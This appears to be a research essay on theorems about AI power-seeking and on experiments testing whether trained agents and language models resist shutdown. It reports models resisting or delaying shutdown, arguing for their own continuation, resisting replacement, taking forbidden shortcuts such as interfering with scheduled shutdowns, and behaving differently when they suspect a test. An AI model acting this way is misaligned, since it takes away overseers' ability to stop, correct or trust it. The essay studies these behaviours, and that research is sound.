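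Thorstad makes a similar point about what he calls "designer neutrality". A theorem that assumes nothing about designers can show at most that they should use some judgement, and anyone who thinks good judgement will be too hard has to argue for that separately. He also doubts that designers of advanced systems must write goals as bare formulas. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and said that its goal would be to save lives. This hypothetical answer is evidence that the model understands what people mean by such a request, but it is much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the power to act.

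### Training and the principle of indifference

The theorems belong to a wider family of arguments. The general form, given in the forum post *counting arguments in ai safety*, is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack one such argument about "schemers", AI systems that secretly plan to gain power while pretending to share people's interests. The argument, which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had discussed, is that training is likely to produce schemers because so many different goals would lead a model to scheme and still get high reward.

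Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. Suppose a neural network is trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. The number of functions that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions get most other sums wrong. If training picked one of them at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new sums, but in practice such networks do generalise.

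Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent bad functions by deliberately training some that classified nearly all their training data correctly but did no better than chance on new data. Many of these bad networks lie close, in parameter space, to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Bad solutions may far outnumber good ones, but training doesn't choose among solutions at random.

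Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. It works for the six faces of a die because people design dice to land on each face equally often. Applied to all the three-dimensional orientations of a die, it would wrongly predict that dice often come to rest balanced on a corner. As with Dreamland, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

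This affects the inference from numbers of goals to expectations about a trained system, but not the proofs, which are only about the numbers. In the addition example, training succeeded against odds that would take hundreds of millions of digits to write out. A ratio of three to one, or even a thousand to one, is therefore no obstacle to a training process that favors the less numerous goals.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that one could swap without changing the network's skills. They think a goal is a summary of how a system behaves. If so, permuting an agent's rewards might not correspond to anything training could have produced.

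In forum replies to the essay, one commenter pointed out that overfitting used to be a real problem, and that networks now avoid it because engineers worked out how to prevent it. Nobody yet has equally reliable methods for giving an AI system the right goals, so success against overfitting doesn't show that worrying about goals is unreasonable. Another commenter agreed that the strict counting argument was very weak, because a uniform distribution over goals is a bad model of training. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, in which he argues only that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reject this version too, because one could have made the same argument about overfitting.

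The parody is a good objection to inferring a probability from a count, but it does not show that training tends to produce systems that accept shutdown. The arithmetic examples all follow a single rule, which the network can also apply to new sums. The CoinRun agents also generalised from a regular pattern in their training, but they ran past the coin.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

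Thorstad argues that even if most capable agents would avoid shutdown, this falls well short of what people usually want the theorems to support. The argument for existential catastrophe needs the premise that many intelligent agents would pursue some means so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power. He calls this premise "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit".

Avoiding shutdown matters at a later step in that argument, when the question is why people wouldn't just switch off an agent that is already trying to take control. The theorem suggests that the agent would resist, but it doesn't show that the agent would try to take control in the first place. An agent can also value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which may seek power without trying to destroy every competitor,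 partly because they may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense, either. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but each would accept whatever any other suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. He expects one agent's power to come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

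A dispute over an off switch is a case of that kind. To stay on while people keep trying to switch it off, an agent has to limit what they can do. How much it must limit them depends on how determined they are and how easily it can escape them. Thorstad grants that the argument would succeed if agents saw the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. The 2021 theorem can't show whether they would see it that way, because people's behaviour is fixed in its environments.

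### Random desires

Two philosophers have studied what follows from rational choice alone, without reinforcement learning. Both still assume that the agent chooses what best serves its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. A desire function assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her more.

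Gallow says that Sia has a "bias" towards an act if she has more than a $1/n$ chance of choosing it from a menu of $n$ acts. This is a weak standard, since with ten acts an 11% chance is enough. He finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping her present desires and towards having more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources as such, although pursuing these may sometimes overlap with keeping choices open.

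A small calculation shows how the bias against chance arises. Suppose the values of all outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Sia can have one outcome for certain or take either of two gambles, each a coin toss between two further outcomes. The certain outcome is the best option about 38% of the time, and each gamble about 31%. A gamble's value is the average of two outcomes' values, so it is seldom extremely high or low, and the best of several options usually has an extreme value. With only one gamble available, the bias disappears and each option is best half the time.

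This bias can work against the bias towards more choices. If shutdown and the three rooms at the robot's fork each lead to one certain outcome, Sia enters the hall with probability 3/4, as the corridor robot did. If each room instead leads to a coin toss between two outcomes, the probability falls to 67.5%. If each room leads to a lottery over many outcomes, every room is worth close to 1/2, so shutdown beats all of them about half the time.

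Gallow made the same point to a reader who expected most random agents to gain power early and use it later. More plans begin this way, but they also leave more to chance. Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the reader's example.

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent would pursue. What it pursues also depends on the costs and the risk of failure. Some people reply that a superintelligence such as Sia could acquire wealth or technology at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about Sia's desires.

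Critics have questioned the model from both sides. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. Others object that Gallow treats the value of each possible world as independent of the rest, whereas a real agent would value similar worlds similarly. Gallow agreed that the way he spreads probability over desires was the right thing to challenge, and asked what distribution critics would use instead. That is a fair question, and it applies to the 2021 theorem too. Gallow concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence is likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

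### When power is worth the risk

Tarsney defends a more general form of convergence. The random utilities in his model represent ignorance about an agent's goals, and he doesn't claim that real AI systems get their goals at random. He measures power by the range of *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) that an agent can bring about.

If one situation offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller in every direction, an agent with any preferences is almost certain to choose the larger set and will accept some small risk to get there. As in the 2021 theorem, the smaller set only has to fit inside the larger one after the outcomes are permuted, though a random agent may then be equally likely to choose either set.

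Survival fits this pattern. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, and Tarsney suggests that, with a little idealisation, a living agent could produce the same one by doing nothing. Gallow doesn't build this into the decisions he studies, which may explain why he finds no general bias towards survival. But Tarsney's idealisation fails if outcomes record whether the agent is switched on. In that case, an agent that wants to be off can't get what it wants by staying on and doing nothing, although it may be able to switch itself off later.

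Most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two situations with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome and then gets one of the other three at random. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

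| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants to avoid a single disaster, and the second wants the best chance of a single success. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't predict which position a random agent will choose. Permuting the utilities doesn't help, because an agent that is easy to please stays easy to please under any permutation.

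The difficulty disappears for *absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other position can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes their value only slightly. He therefore thinks convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining nearly complete control.

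How much risk such an agent would take to gain absolute power depends on its alternatives. Suppose success would secure its favourite outcome, worth 1, and failure is worth 0. If it can expect 0.5 without trying, it will try whenever its chance of success is above 50%. If it can expect 0.9 by cooperating with people, it will try only when that chance is above 90%.

Tarsney says even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He thinks it would be more useful to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when success is doubtful and failure has serious consequences, but this requires a well-founded distribution over its goals, which nobody has yet supplied. If advanced agents instead live in a world like today's, where even the most powerful can't hope to get close to absolute power and pursuing it is risky, he expects instrumental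 convergence to be of relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

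## What do experiments with trained agents show?

A small experiment could test how well counts of reward functions predict what trained agents do. One could train robots in the corridor on each of the 120 arrangements of its rewards and count the arrangements under which most of them enter the hall. Because training involves chance, each arrangement needs many runs. A hundred runs per arrangement makes 12,000 in all, which would take little compute when the policy is a small table. Saving a copy of each policy at several points would show how the count changes with training. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it should approach 90 arrangements for the hall and 30 for shutdown if training gets close to the optimum. The first updates, on average, favour the hall for only 75 arrangements and shutdown for 45.

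A second environment, with Thorstad's nine Dreamland states in place of the single shutdown state, would help to explain the result. There, only a quarter of the orbit favours the rooms for a far-sighted robot. If most trained robots then entered Dreamland, the number of resting places would account for their choice. If most still headed for the rooms, something else would have to be the cause, such as a bias in the starting policy.

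Testing Krakovna and Kramar's result requires a different experiment, because their result is for a fixed training reward. Researchers could train many copies of an agent on the same task, move them to an unfamiliar place with one shutdown state and $n$ suitable recurrent states, and count how many avoid shutdown. If all training-compatible goals were equally likely, then, ignoring ties, at least half the copies should avoid shutdown for $n = 1$ and at least nine tenths for $n = 9$. If the fractions were well below these, that would be evidence against the assumption that the goals are equally likely.

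Nobody appears to have published either experiment. *The Veto Variable* describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as analytic rather than experimental, and treats it as an open question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable. The available evidence comes from studies of small gridworlds and language models, none of which measured how many of the reward functions in an orbit lead to power-seeking.

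### Gridworlds

Edouard Harris, in *Summary of the sequence* (2022), computed POWER for agents in gridworlds, simple maps of square cells. On a three-by-three grid, an agent has more POWER in the centre than in a corner. In a maze, a short-sighted agent has roughly the same POWER at every junction, while a far-sighted one has the most POWER near the middle of the maze. Harris also modelled pairs of agents and found that agents with unrelated goals tend to compete by default. He called the results "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis".

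However, Harris explains in a footnote that the results use optimal policies, computed by value iteration for randomly sampled reward functions. None of the policies came from gradient-based training, so the experiments extend the 2021 paper's calculations to environments too large to work out by hand. *The Veto Variable* cites them as a case in which researchers have measured power-seeking, but Harris measured how useful a position would be to an optimal agent.

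The software, which Harris's company Gladstone AI released as POWERplay, could still be a good starting point for a direct test. One could replace value iteration with a policy-gradient learner. Harris, who co-founded the company, has suggested plotting an agent's POWER along its path to see whether it first rises and then falls as the agent nears its goal. Doing this with trained policies would show whether learned behaviour also follows that pattern.

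Other researchers have trained agents in gridworlds with an off switch, but used only a few reward functions. One environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) has a button that disables interruptions, and an agent gets the highest reward by pressing it. Some learning algorithms give the agent no incentive to press it. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of each action by assuming the agent will act as well as possible afterwards, so an interruption that temporarily overrides the agent's choices need not lower the estimated value of those choices.

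Small details can also decide what an agent learns. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) tested a safeguard that puts an agent into a simulation while a human controls it. With part of the safeguard missing, a Q-learning agent never learned to disable its off switch in 10,000 trials, even though interruptions reduced its reward. After the experimenters moved the button by one cell and changed one reward, the agent disabled the switch every time. A direct test should therefore use more than one layout.

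The experiments in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) come closer to what the theorems are about. The researchers trained neural networks with PPO and A2C, two gradient-based methods, in gridworlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. In an example that Thorstad describes, an episode lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. Agents that get the usual reward for coins often learn to press it, because the extra steps let them collect more.

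Cullen and colleagues also trained agents with a reward called DReST, which discourages them from consistently choosing one episode length over another. On unfamiliar levels, their neutrality scores were 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, where 1 means an even split between the available lengths. With two lengths, 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21.

Here gradient-based training produced agents that delayed shutdown, while agents trained with the DReST reward chose much more evenly between delaying it and not. This is some support for the view that training is easy to redirect in small environments. But DReST depends on which lengths the agent chose in earlier episodes, which means it is not a permutation of the coin rewards, so the comparison doesn't show what share of an orbit would favour delaying shutdown.

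### Language models that get a request to stop

Many more studies have tested language models. Typically, researchers give a model a task, tell it partway through that it should stop or is about to be shut down, and record what it does.

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known tests. According to Thorstad's account, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would lead to shutdown. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding the instruction reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when it was also told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with the task, and 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

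Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a stricter measure, which counts anything except immediate compliance as a failure. A failure isn't necessarily resistance, because the measure also counts harmless delays, such as the model trying to hand in its answers first. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 7% of 1,000 runs without an instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the researchers told it in advance to comply. It complied in all 1,000 when they made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply, and it still did so when they said that the model would be wiped and replaced.

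In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) used records of agents at work instead of maths puzzles. They inserted stop requests into records from programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and real developers' sessions (SWE-chat). In the main experiment, which had 63,000 trials, the models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from their trusted operator. A smaller experiment left out this check. The table gives the percentage of responses that did not comply.

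| Model | Programming, with check | Command line, with check | Developer sessions, with check | Programming, no check | Command line, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
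| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 23.0 |

These rates are not comparable with Palisade's. Each trial covers only a model's immediate response to the request, and in most of the failures on the two benchmarks, the model carried on with the task. Palisade counted a model as resisting only if it managed to keep answering problems after it should have shut down.

A low rate isn't always a good sign, either, because some of the models that were quickest to obey their operator were also the easiest for others to stop. Biyani and colleagues also hid stop requests in files and query results that the agents read while working, where a careful agent should ignore them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 such runs and Grok 4.6 in 15, while Qwen never did.

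### Why a model might carry on

Google DeepMind attributes this to ambiguous instructions. The user asked the model to finish the maths and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, but didn't say which mattered more. In a third of the runs in which Gemini didn't comply at once, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The researchers compare this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game might reasonably treat the announcement as another puzzle.

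Ambiguity explains much of the resistance, since clearer instructions reduced it substantially. It explains Grok 4's behavior less well, because the model still resisted in two thirds of runs when told to allow shutdown even if that meant not finishing the task. In the developer sessions used by Biyani and colleagues, 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. But failures were rare in these sessions, so such cases made up less than 1% of all trials there.

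A trained drive to finish tasks would explain some of what remains. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini always complied if the shutdown request came after they had handed in their answers. In one of Biyani and colleagues' trials, Kimi confirmed that a request was genuine and then asked for a delay because its finished work was "unsubmitted". In 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the setting, the model's explanation was that the task took priority. Such explanations may not reflect what caused the behaviour, but they are consistent with Google DeepMind's finding.

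Such a drive could be a habit of carrying on, or it could depend partly on what helps the task. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) offers a way to distinguish the two. The study gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models took 57 of these shortcuts, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

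The researchers then changed one condition at a time. When the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure could not succeed, they took the shortcut in 37. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, they took it in 17 runs if it helped with the task, but in only one if it didn't. A mere habit would not depend so much on whether the shortcut was useful, so this is good evidence that some of the behaviour is instrumental. However, the figures combine shutdown with several other kinds of shortcut.

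In the comments on Google DeepMind's study, one reader argued that the results simply showed instrumental convergence, since a model that can't finish its task when it is off has a reason to stay on. A co-author distinguished a *narrow* form, in which the model protects the task it has just been given, from a *general* form, in which training has made it try to survive whatever the task. The co-author thought that the narrow form and instruction-following were enough to explain the results. The reader replied that the narrow form is already dangerous, because the same reasoning would recur with almost any new task. They agreed about most of the facts and mainly disagreed about whether people could control the narrow form with well-chosen instructions.

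Self-preserving behaviour could also come from imitation, since language models learn from text in which people and fictional machines try to stay alive. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows that example text can be enough to produce this behaviour, without any reward for survival. The researchers fine-tuned models on short answers that treated continued operation as valuable, for instance because shutdown would lose unfinished work. The models then argued for their own continuation in new conversations of up to eight turns. But arguing against shutdown is milder than preventing it, and imitation doesn't easily explain why the models in Google DeepMind's tests accepted shutdown so readily once they had finished the maths.

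Finally, a model may be playing a role. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model saw the same figures twice, once playing the existing system and once playing the proposed replacement. The "self-preservation rate" is how often a model recommended keeping the existing system when playing it and switching when playing the replacement. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that doesn't reason before answering.

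A model that always argued for its assigned role would score 100% on this test without caring about survival. Migliarini and colleagues therefore also asked the models to judge the same cases as outsiders. Models mostly kept to their outsider verdict when they played the replacement, but those with the highest rates often departed from it when they played the existing system. This suggests that the bias is mainly towards resisting replacement, rather than towards arguing equally for either role. However, the prompt still defines the "self" that the model defends, so the results can't show whether a model would defend itself without an assigned role.

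### Does reinforcement learning make it more common?

If reinforcement learning makes models pursue goals more consistently, it might also make them resist shutdown more often. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues compared instrumental behaviour in models trained with reinforcement learning and models trained with human feedback. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe the paper's benchmark, InstrumentalEval, as narrow and as mixing what models can do with what they tend to do. A more basic problem is that models from different developers also differ in size, data and safety training, so a difference between the two groups may not come from reinforcement learning.

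Comparisons within one family of models avoid some of this, but their results don't all agree. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which models with more training from human feedback more often said they would prefer to avoid shutdown. It also warns that choosing such an answer doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive.

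In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to betray the opponent and then made more selfish choices in other tests. The experiment cleanly compares one model before and after training, but it did not involve shutdown.

Migliarini and colleagues found a difference in the other direction. The self-preservation rate was 76.6% for the "Instruct" version of Qwen3-30B and 33.2% for the "Thinking" version, which developers had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Much of this difference may come from the reasoning itself. For gpt-oss-20b, raising the reasoning setting from low to high cut the rate from 69.8% to 37.9% without further training. The models may also have recognized the test's purpose. Telling the Thinking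 version that it was being evaluated lowered its rate by 13.5 percentage points, while the Instruct version's rate rose slightly.

These results fit the finding that o3 became more responsive during training to what it thought its grader preferred. If reinforcement learning makes a model better at doing whatever seems to score well, its effect on how the model responds to shutdown will depend on what the model thinks will score well. The theorems allow for this because they concern what happens across many reward functions.

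### Why one model can't settle the matter

Suppose one hypothesis is that training leads to shutdown avoidance for three quarters of the reward functions in an orbit, and another is that it does so for half. We train a single agent on a reward function drawn at random from the orbit. If the agent avoids shutdown, that result is 1.5 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. If it accepts shutdown, that result is half as likely under the first. Either result is weak evidence, so it would take many agents to decide between the two hypotheses.

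Even this assumes that rewards are drawn at random, and developers don't choose them that way. They try to make models follow instructions, and they often train similar models on similar data, so thirteen language models are not thirteen independent draws from an orbit. If all thirteen accepted shutdown, that could be because developers had deliberately trained them to, and the theorems don't rule out that such training can succeed.

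For a related reason, a model that resists doesn't confirm the theorems. Imitation, a misunderstood instruction or a habit of finishing tasks could cause the resistance, even if the model has no stable goal and the environment lacks the symmetries that Turner and colleagues require. To support applying the theorems to trained agents, an experiment would have to show that the share of agents that resist changes with the number of outcomes available by resisting and by complying, as those counts predict.

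Compliance is also hard to interpret. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant in their tests. They also tested only goals given in context, not goals that training might have instilled. And models may behave differently if they recognise a test. Two other language models judged the command-line transcripts 97.5% likely, on average, to be evaluations. For the developer sessions, the average was 43% before the stop request and 79% after it.

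In one case, a low rate of resistance appears to come from too much deference. When Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark scores and the models' own names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced in at least half the trials for nearly every rival, including rivals with lower scores. An agent that yields to everyone will pass most shutdown tests, but passing them doesn't show how agents trained by the same method with other rewards would behave.

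Researchers could run a version of the direct test on a small language model. They could write a text game with four endings, one of which is shutdown, and fine-tune several copies of the model on each of the 24 possible rankings of the endings. An optimal policy would avoid shutdown under 18 of the rankings. If the copies avoided it under far fewer or far more than 18, that would suggest the model's earlier training still mattered more than the new reward. Researchers could repeat the count as training continued to see whether that influence fades.
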